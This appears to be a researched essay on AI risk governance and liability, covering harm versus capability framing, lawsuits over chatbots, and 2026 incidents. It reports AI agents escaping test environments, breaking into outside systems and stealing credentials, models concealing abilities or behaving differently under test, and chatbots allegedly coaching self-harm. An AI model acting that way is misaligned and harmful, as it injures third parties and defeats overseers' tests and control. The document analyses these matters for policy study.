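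Ministers and critics disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle said that the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had previously committed to tackling a whole range of harms through the institute. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the 2023 mandate. Both accounts could be true if the institute had promised to study social harms but put most of its effort elsewhere, in which case the government mainly dropped a commitment rather than existing work.

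The timing of Britain's decision to drop "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute suggests a political motive. Days earlier, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had said at a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Britain declined to sign that summit's declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, as Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic as part of its plan for economic growth. These events don't prove that Britain was following Washington, but they are consistent with a government that wanted to look friendly to industry.

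Capability framing alone can't explain the new list. Fraud and child sexual abuse already harm identifiable victims, and the institute gained a team to work on them with the Home Office. Ministers left out bias but added these harms, so they were not simply putting future dangers ahead of present ones.

The capability-centred framing helps to explain how Kyle defended the choice to prioritise weapons over bias. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he cited tests in which models had reached PhD-level performance on questions in chemistry and biology. He said that the institute's staff were not deciding what counts as bias, because "they are not politicians" but scientists. He thus treated discrimination as a political question and weapons as a scientific one. Measuring a model's knowledge of chemistry is a scientific task, but Kyle made a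 political choice when he decided that this work deserved the institute's time more than biased software did.

Kyle was at least entitled to make the change, and he had to defend it. Ten days later, he wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the parliamentary committee on science and technology, to explain it (Kyle, 2025). He said his department was dealing with bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for discrimination, and through work on AI assurance. He did not say that either programme had access to companies' unreleased models. A company that removes a risk from its safety framework, as OpenAI did with persuasion, does not have to send anyone a similar explanation.

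Political circumstances better explain why the change came that month. The language of capabilities helped ministers present it as a matter of competence.

### The case for expert warnings

DAIR's principle that those "most impacted" should have a say is hard to apply when a danger threatens everybody. An engineered pathogen would kill infants, people in countries without an AI industry and people who had never heard of the model used to help make it. No consultation could include them all, and DAIR's list of affected groups doesn't mention them. Someone also has to compile such a list, and four researchers compiled this one.

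Affected groups can't examine a model before its release. In early August 2026, Astra had no customers who could complain, so test results were the only warning available. Other high-risk industries have learned from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that irreversible harms would remove that chance. They add that a model might conceal its abilities from its testers. Ordinary users would then be even less likely to notice them.

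Not all the warnings come from people with something to sell. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed the May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. They included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but also Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor who had just left Google. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Statement on AI Extinction* highlights two other signatories, the philosopher David Chalmers and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. DAIR's suspicion of academics funded by Silicon Valley doesn't apply to McKibben. Employees who warn that their own company's product is dangerous are usually acting against their financial interest.

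These replies justify giving technical experts access to unreleased models and taking their warnings seriously, but they don't show that the same experts should decide how much danger is acceptable. Starr's division of labour resembles a trial, where jurors reach a verdict on DNA evidence without running the laboratory. If a catastrophe would affect everyone, everyone has a claim to be represented in the decision, which favours a legislature over a company's safety committee. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could help attackers, but legislators who oversee intelligence agencies handle a similar problem by meeting in private.

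### Asking a thousand Americans

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that organises public consultations on technology, tried to bring the public into this work in June 2023. It recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the population by age, gender, income and region (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would meet some of the participants and respond to the findings.

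Participants saw pairs of statements about making AI safe for the public and chose the one that mattered more to them, and they could also add their own. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote 44, including all of the top five. The highest-ranked statement was that people should fully understand AI systems, because relying too much on something they don't understand is "a huge concern".

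When the organisers grouped the statements into 15 categories, oversight, public understanding and governance came top, ahead of every specific danger. Misuse ranked highest among the dangers. Fears about advanced AI, including an AI takeover, ranked above concerns about unequal treatment of different groups. The averages depend on how people worded the statements, so small differences mean little, but the result does not support the idea that the public would put bias first if asked.

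The organisers also influenced the outcome by removing statements they could not act on, including one that humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all. As a result, participants could rank the technology's risks but could not reject the technology itself. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans would also contain few, if any, of the border-crossers and content moderators on DAIR's list.

Six participants then met OpenAI. One said that AI might weaken people's ability to think independently, much as satellite navigation had weakened their sense of direction, and that she could see herself "falling into that same trap". In its written response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and promised to support research in line with the recommendations, but it did not commit to a threshold or a deadline. Overreliance is not among the capabilities that OpenAI's 2025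 framework tracks and, like persuasion, would be hard to include. The exercise got OpenAI to explain itself publicly, but OpenAI faced no consequences if it did nothing more.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes work with Anthropic in which about 1,000 Americans helped write a set of principles, which the two organisations then used to train a model. This gave the public influence over how a model behaves, but not over what level of danger should make a developer stop. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did address such thresholds, and drew on two workshops in late 2024 with people from universities, companies, civil society and government. They took part as experts rather than as members of the public.

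### Who writes the categories, who can contest them, and who gets a remedy

Under capability framing, developers write most of the risk categories, and government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute write the rest. Harm framing gives more of this work to legislators, who drafted the EU AI Act's list of high-risk areas, and to organisations that collect complaints. Those organisations have to choose which injuries to pursue, so people without an advocate can be left out under this framing too.

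People can contest a finding about a model's capabilities only if they can run the model and produce a different test result. To contest a finding about harm, they need to know about the decision that caused it. A job applicant rejected by a supermarket can challenge her score only if she learns that she was scored, whereas the supermarket can lobby to keep hiring off the list of recognised risks before she applies.

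Capability thresholds are meant to prevent injuries, so they give individuals no remedy. If California fined a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, a fraud victim would receive none of the money. Framing risk as harm can lead to a payment, as it did for Jake Moffatt against Air Canada, but only for people who can identify their loss and the company responsible. Testing a model's abilities would not create a duty to tell a job applicant that software had scored her.

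## Where harm-based rules leave developers without duties before deployment

Jake Moffatt could claim C$812 from Air Canada because he lost money by relying on its chatbot. A developer can spend months training a model, testing it and using it inside the company before anyone has a claim like his. Critics of harm-centred framing say that nobody can hold the developer to account during those months, however dangerous the model becomes.

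### What a harm-based duty needs

Harm-based rules depend on either a use of AI or an injury. A *use-based* law gives an organisation duties when it starts using AI for a purpose that the law names, such as hiring. *Injury law*, which includes negligence and product liability, lets someone who has suffered a loss claim money from whoever caused it.

| What the rule needs | After release | During training and internal use |
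|---|---|---|
| A use or an injury | The supermarket scores applicants, or a chatbot quotes the wrong fare | The only user is the developer, and usually nobody outside has lost anything |
| A causal link | The claimant can show what the system told her and what she did next | There is only a chance that the model will contribute to an injury later, perhaps through a thief |
| A defendant | The claimant can sue the deployer, the developer or both | The developer is easy to identify, but nobody yet has grounds to sue it |
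| A payment | A court can put a price on the loss | There is no loss to price, and a future catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns |

A developer's own use of a model may not be among the uses listed in law. The AI Act's high-risk list, for example, includes hiring but not AI research. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite an analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up research, out of regulators' sight. They add that the general-purpose model underneath a hiring tool might learn during training to deceive people or get around safety measures, before anyone had thought of using it for hiring.

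The developer does have some duty in this period. American negligence law expects companies to take reasonable care, and a company can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors are equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court weighed the cost of a radio against the value of the lost cargo and found the practice unreasonable. By the same reasoning, a developer that keeps a dangerous model on a badly protected server is already careless. But nobody can make it answer for that in a negligence suit until somebody steals the model and does damage with it, so in Bovens's terms it is an actor with an obligation but no forum.

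### The industry's case for regulating use

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants lawmakers to leave developers without duties before deployment. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the firm, Perault (2025) compares AI models to hammers. A person who attacks someone with a hammer commits a crime, but legislatures don't respond by regulating how companies make hammers. He also points to the protocols behind websites and email, whose developers had no special regulatory obligations, while people who used the protocols to break the law remained liable.

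Perault argues that existing law already covers most of what people fear. Fraud and discrimination are illegal whether or not someone uses AI to commit them. In his view, prosecutors mainly need money and technical training. A law on model development would provide neither, and would add costs that a large company could absorb more easily than a start-up.

a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* describes regulating development as a "bank shot", the stroke in billiards where a player bounces the ball off the side of the table. A lawmaker who wants less fraud can aim at fraud directly, and doesn't need to make every toolmaker forecast how somebody might misuse its product. In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast episode, Perault and two colleagues add that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and quick to go out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree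 with much of that criticism where the rules depend on training compute. They note that o1-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have escaped the threshold in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed later that year.

The firm's guide would have courts presume that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce, unless responsibility clearly lies with the developer, for instance because it designed the product to do wrong. The firm doesn't propose immunity for developers, and it accepts that children and medical uses may need special rules. But it suggests a legal limit on damages, a deadline for claims that runs from a product's release, and a rule that each defendant pays only its own share of the blame.

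a16z invests in AI companies, so it stands to gain if they avoid these costs. The guide addresses this by saying that the firm's funds last 10 to 20 years, which gives it reason to want a market that the public trusts. That is a reason to avoid scandals that would hurt its investments. It is a weaker reason to make companies pay for harm to strangers, or for harm that appears after a fund has closed.

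Perault's history is also selective. Aviation authorities require makers of aircraft software to document their work throughout development and can audit those records, as Kierans and colleagues describe. Governments chose that approach because waiting for a crash was unacceptable. The hammer is a poor comparison because it can't hurt the public while it is still in the factory, unlike explosives, whose factories governments regulate.

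For a16z, "regulating use" mostly means punishing illegal conduct after it happens, whereas the European Union's version requires an employer to take precautions before screening anyone. The a16z guide opposes compulsory audits and impact assessments, so its approach would also remove some of the protection a use-based law gives the rejected job applicant.

### Dangers that users can't see

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that rules on use can't deal with some of the worst risks, because users can do little to detect dangerous properties that a model developed in training. Users might even be the victims of a model that blackmails or defrauds them, and a law requiring them to use it responsibly would then make no sense.

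They also doubt that legislators can list the dangerous uses in advance. A general-purpose model may enable new kinds of scientific, commercial or military activity, and most legislators are generalists with little time to study AI. Legislators who listed hiring and credit in 2021 could not have anticipated every service companies have since built on language models.

Legislators can respond by drafting broadly, but this also causes problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and corporate users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to services or jobs. The definition included minor decisions that contributed to a major one. Since a social media algorithm decides who sees a vacancy, an employer might have needed an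 impact assessment to advertise a job on social media. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the example of a small business, which the bill would have exempted, but their point would still apply to a larger employer such as a supermarket chain.

Rick Korzekwa, of the research group AI Impacts, makes a broader objection in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023). He describes a common kind of proposal in which a company builds an AI system, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This approach is based on the assumption that most of the harm happens after release, as it does with a faulty brake line. He argues that an advanced AI system could do damage during development by copying itself to other computers, manipulating staff or exploiting a hardware flaw. This was a forecast when he wrote it in February 2023, but in 2026 developers' agents attacked outside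 systems during tests.

Korzekwa also doubts that a final test can show how a system will behave once people are using it. One of his examples comes from a simulation of evolution by the researcher Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster:

1. Each time an organism mutated, the program paused and measured the mutant's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment.
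2. It deleted any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent.
3. Reproduction rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again.
4. Ofria found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop reproducing, so they passed the test and reproduced quickly everywhere else.

Ofria's procedure deleted the organisms that performed badly in the test and kept the ones that happened to pass it, without any organism intending to deceive him. Developers could make the same mistake by training a model until it stops misbehaving in their tests.

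This objection applies to capability thresholds as well as harm-based rules, because thresholds also rely on tests. Korzekwa concludes that policies have to assume nobody can yet verify that a highly capable system is safe. He offers no alternative model and allows that product-style rules may help alongside other measures.

In October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic filed a prospectus warning that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports another warning, that AI used in Anthropic's own research could advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate new models. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus,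 so these warnings don't show how likely the problems are, but they make it harder for Anthropic to claim later that nobody could have foreseen them.

### When the developer can't pay

Supporters of injury law can answer that it works in advance, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, including while training the model. The strength of that reason depends on how much the company could pay.

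In a hypothetical case, a developer is worth $50 billion and its next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in damage.

- The expected loss to everyone is 1 per cent of $500 billion, or $5 billion.
- The developer can't pay more than it has, so the most it can expect to pay is 1 per cent of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion.

Liability therefore gives the developer a tenth of the incentive it should have. Suppose a safety measure costing $1 billion would halve the risk. It would save the public an expected $2.5 billion, so it is worth buying. But it would reduce the developer's own expected payment by only $0.25 billion, so a developer considering liability alone would not buy it.

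A defendant with too little money to pay a court's judgment is partly protected from it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause tend to take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. They also have less reason to buy insurance, since it would mostly cover losses they would never have had to pay.

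The figures are different for the largest developers. According to the New Republic, outside estimates valued Anthropic at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion before its share sale, so on paper it could pay $500 billion in full. However, that valuation depends on future profits that investors would stop expecting after a catastrophe. Anthropic has also agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, and those suppliers could have claims on the same assets as the victims. Even a company worth $2 trillion could cover only a tenth of $20 trillion in damage, the same ratio as in the illustration.

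The problem is far worse for start-ups, which a16z most wants to protect. A company worth $50 million that faced the same 1 per cent risk would expect to pay at most $500,000, or one ten-thousandth of the expected loss. A cap on damages would have a similar effect on rich companies. With a $1 billion cap, the developer in the illustration would expect to pay $10 million, or one five-hundredth of the expected loss.

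All these calculations assume that the victims win. If they could prove the causal link only half the time, every expected payment by the developer would halve. But the calculations also leave out other reasons to take care. The company's owners and staff might be among the victims of a pandemic, and customers might leave after a much smaller accident.

Governments often require insurance where defendants might be unable to pay damages, as they do for drivers. Insurers then charge careless customers more, which restores some of the incentive to take care. For AI, that insurance may not be available. Anthropic's prospectus warns that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Insurers are also cautious about ordinary AI losses. Bloomberg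 Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review which found that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI, covering general liability policies in 49 American states. Such exclusions could leave a supermarket that uses AI uninsured, as well as the laboratory that developed it.

Nuclear power has a similar gap between possible damage and available money. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can buy. Victims of a moderate accident get paid quickly, but the cap doesn't reduce the damage from a severe one. In addition to imposing liability, the United States licenses and inspects reactors before accidents happen.

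### Injuries that training itself causes

Many scholars who start from harm disagree with the industry slogan "Regulate use, not development." In April 2023, while European legislators were deciding whether the AI Act should cover general-purpose models, the AI Now Institute published a policy brief arguing that it should. Timnit Gebru supported the brief a few weeks after she co-wrote DAIR's statement against the pause letter. The brief argued that developers make decisions about data and design that every later product inherits and that the companies buying a model can't correct. It called for duties throughout a model's development and said developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The final Act does impose duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

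The criticism that harm-based rules leave developers without duties until release is therefore fair to a16z but not to these scholars. The scholars' proposals still leave part of the gap open. Records of training data would reveal copied books or underpaid labour, but not a model's ability to break into a computer network. The AI Now brief also warned that narrow tests could become a box-ticking exercise.

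Some harm has already happened by the time a developer finishes training, and capability tests don't detect it:

- **The people who prepare the data.** In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. They had done the work months before anyone outside the company could use ChatGPT. Developers seldom report on such work.
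- **The people who wrote the data.** Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of their books. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and its insurance didn't cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.
- **The people who live near the data centre.** A training run uses the same electricity and water whether or not the company ever releases the model.

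In the authors' case, injury law applied to conduct before release. All four elements were present, because the copying was the injury and the authors could identify who had done it. Copyright law also sets damages for each infringed work, so they didn't have to prove how much they had lost. The Kenyan workers had no such law to rely on. The gap before deployment is therefore narrower than critics suggest, because harm-based law can govern training that injures someone, though it has difficulty with training that only creates a danger.

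Even copyright holders can find it hard to pursue a developer in court. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that a group of writers, including the journalist John Carreyrou, had to bring separate suits against Anthropic, Apple, Google and three other companies, as the companies had wanted (Law360, *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*). Separate suits are likely to cost the writers more than a single one.

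### The lawsuits over chatbots

Injury law can apply to developers once they release a model to the public. The first prominent case over a death was against Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including product liability claims. The judge also let her pursue claims against Google for allegedly contributing to a component of the product. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle her case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms. No court decided whether the chatbot was defective, so later claimants have no verdict on that question to rely on.

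The suits against OpenAI are at an earlier stage and growing in number. Matt and Maria Raine sued in 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, in a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents families and users, announced three more suits. One is on behalf of the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The other two plaintiffs say that months of conversation with ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy and wrongful death among the claims. These accounts of harm come from the plaintiffs' side.

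OpenAI disputes the causal link in the Raine case. A user's death has many possible causes, and the user took part in the conversation. Some of the newer claimants never used ChatGPT. Vandana Joshi's husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and the Hindustan Times reports that she is suing over the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. James Gates alleges in his suit that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence. If courts accept claims like these, phishing victims could have better prospects than existing law suggests, although a model's part in a phishing email is much harder to recognise.

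The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, are suing OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT guided her through giving up her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers rely on the Model Spec, in which OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behaviour. OpenAI made the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override, but gave its guidance on medical advice less force. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection Wan needed. The argument matters because some places require a claimant who alleges a faulty design to show that the manufacturer could have used a safer one at reasonable cost. OpenAI had not answered in court when IBTimes UK reported the case in October.

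To decide whether ChatGPT's design was defective, a court hearing a suit of this kind would have to examine choices OpenAI made while building the model. A developer that expects such scrutiny has some reason to choose carefully before release. But the scrutiny comes late. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Wan had used, from its consumer app the day after she died, for unrelated reasons, and the suit was filed eight months later.

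The Wan case could also discourage companies from publishing detailed rules, since a lawyer can compare one rule with another. The a16z guide argues that developers shouldn't face more liability because they tried to anticipate harm. That is its most persuasive proposal, though courts would need to distinguish a company that tried and failed from one that saw the danger and did nothing.

### European product liability from December 2026

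The European Union has made some of these claims easier to bring. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files.

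The Directive also makes it easier to prove causation. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Component makers can also be liable, so a claimant could pursue the laboratory behind a chatbot as well as the firm that sold it. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims, but the European Commission abandoned it in early 2025.

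Two kinds of claimant remain outside the Directive:

- **The rejected job applicant.** Discrimination and purely financial loss don't count as damage under the Directive. She would have to rely on equality law.
- **Anyone harmed by a model that its developer never released.** A manufacturer has a defence if it didn't place the product on the market or put it into service. A developer could probably use this defence if a thief copied its unreleased model and attacked a hospital with it. Nuclear operators have no such excuse. As Kierans and colleagues note, they stay liable for harm that third parties cause if their own security was inadequate.

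Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. A developer surprised by its own model's abilities could make this its main argument in court. A thorough capability test before release would weaken the defence by adding to what people know, so, as with thresholds, a developer might be better off legally if it had tested less carefully.

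### Asking a court to stop development

Courts can award money and also order a defendant to stop doing something, which in principle lets them apply harm-based law before an injury happens. Several plaintiffs are now testing whether such orders can extend to the training of AI models.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported on 13 November that the request was still pending. In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from building self-improving models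 unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

The Habib family's request is closer to the injury they allege. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they want the court to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until its safety has been independently verified. Courts generally try to fit an order to the harm in front of them, so a judge could grant that request without ruling on training. The eight states face a harder task, because a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable teenager has little to do with whether a future model can improve itself.

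On 12 November, non-profits including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an order barring the companies from developing more advanced models. The non-profits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on *public nuisance*, a doctrine about conduct that damages the health or comfort of the community. Both are old, flexible parts of harm-based law, and neither depends on a threshold or a list of uses.

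The plaintiffs have to persuade the court of a danger that mostly hasn't injured anyone yet. They point to executives' own warnings and to recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments. They also allege that the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems" (complaint quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). Much of this is evidence about what models can do. A judge who accepted it would be using harm-based law to regulate development, relying on the same kind of findings that developers now use to decide whether their own thresholds apply.

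## Incidents of 2026 in which developers' own AI agents entered outside systems

The non-profits suing in San Francisco rely partly on a series of breaches that began to come to light in July 2026. In each one, an AI agent that a developer was running for its own purposes entered someone else's computer system. None of the victims was using the agent or had agreed to take part in its work. Critics of harm framing had warned about damage that occurs before any customer is involved. However, the developers have since described causes that lie mostly within their own organisations.

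### What the agents were doing

OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI described the tests as routine internal evaluations of its models' hacking ability. A research model available only inside the company did much of the damage, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

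According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that OpenAI's agents had opened five customer datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests, and reported no effect on other customers' material. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*.

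After OpenAI admitted its role, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the breaches partly to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the testing firm whose environment it was using. Anthropic had believed that the test machines had no internet connection, but they did.

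In the most serious case, the model took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a harmful program that a model had published ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, which Anthropic counts among the three victims. Anthropic didn't identify the owners of the other 14.

The Australian case is harder to classify as training or internal use. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a portal holding statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) places the breach during training. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model. Both accounts can be true, since a developer can train a model on realistic research tasks.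 But if OpenAI's staff wanted the answer for themselves, this was internal use. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records.

Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It gives this one sentence, with no victim, date or cause, so it is unclear from the article whether Meta's agents were in training, testing or internal use.

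| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three victims | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Testing | Testing | Reported as training |
| Who built the model | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who ran it | OpenAI | Anthropic, in a test environment from Irregular | OpenAI |
| Who was harmed | Hugging Face | Three organisations, which Anthropic did not name | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
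| Who disclosed it | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | Anthropic | OpenAI told the agency, and the government told the public |
| Time to disclosure | 3 days after the attack ended for Hugging Face, 8 days for OpenAI | At least 88 days from the earliest breach to the first notice to victims | 84 days from the breach to the notice |
| What followed | A pause in some training, demands from attorneys general, a lawsuit by California | A halt to hacking tests, a temporary halt in training, a reorganisation | A parliamentary hearing, a government review, plans for a regulator, no penalty |

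Anthropic says the standard safeguards on its released products would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI says its own would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, the public had less protection from these models during testing than it would have had after their release. This is the strongest support the incidents give to the charge against harm framing. Commercial pressure and the law both push a company to protect its customers, but it can leave the same protection out of its own experiments without wronging any of them.

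### Eighty-four days

OpenAI was slow both to notice the Medicare breach and to report it. Its security team, reviewing billions of training and test runs, had recorded the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia.

In the meantime, on 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. They did not discuss the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Guardian Australia. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it.

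The notice was a short email, sent at 2.42 am Australian time to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked that mailbox once a day. The email reported a "security vulnerability" and said that an OpenAI model had "identified a way" to make the server run instructions. An outside researcher reporting a flaw in someone else's website might have written the same thing, and nothing in the wording indicated that the company was disclosing its own break-in.

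The Australian government then caused further delay. Services Australia's security team read the email about 36 hours after it arrived and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials nine days after the email. This timeline comes from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request, so much of what Australians know about the delay is public because parliament could demand documents.

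Anthropic did not look for breaches until 23 July, although the earliest dated from April. It had identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the victims on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached only two of the three organisations, neither of which had detected anything.

Services Australia hadn't reported the intrusion before OpenAI's email either. Of the victims whose response is public, only Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, and it is a technology company with its own security team. A hacked organisation may know as little about its injury as the rejected job applicant does about hers, so in both cases the company that caused the harm controls whether the victim can complain.

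After detecting the attack, Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf said that safety restrictions on commercial models stopped it from using them to analyse the attack, so it turned to an open model that it could adapt. The restrictions that hindered the victim were the kind of safeguard that capability thresholds call for.

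OpenAI's later conduct suggests the long delays were avoidable. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Australian legislators on 6 October that it now monitors tests as they run and notifies victims before it fully understands what happened. The week before, it had told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting.

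### Pauses the companies chose

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It later halted some training temporarily and reorganised, as the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, partly in response to the Hugging Face attack. It also delayed a new model, citing safety, days after the Australian breaches became public.

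Each company decided when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. The pauses were a real burden, and they probably came sooner than any regulator would have managed. But outsiders had no agreed test of whether the problem was fixed.

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, an agent in a training run got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's later complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The episode did little or no known damage, but it happened after OpenAI had introduced what it called security hardening and judged its own repairs good enough to continue.

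### California's lawsuit

In August a coalition of attorneys general demanded that OpenAI explain the Hugging Face attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as "released", but OpenAI says it had not released it. The mistake is understandable, since attorneys general usually enforce laws about companies' dealings with customers, but there was no customer in this case.

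California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further, opening a formal investigation in September, serving a subpoena later that month and suing OpenAI on 16 November, as The Vanguard USA reported in *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His suit relies on the same legal grounds as the non-profits' suit four days earlier, public nuisance and unfair competition, but it concerns how OpenAI tests its existing models.

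In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta focuses largely on OpenAI's conduct. He rejects talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He also accuses OpenAI of missing earlier signs that agents had got out, misleading the public about its controls and answering subpoenas mostly with published material. He argues that people who use the internet shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments.

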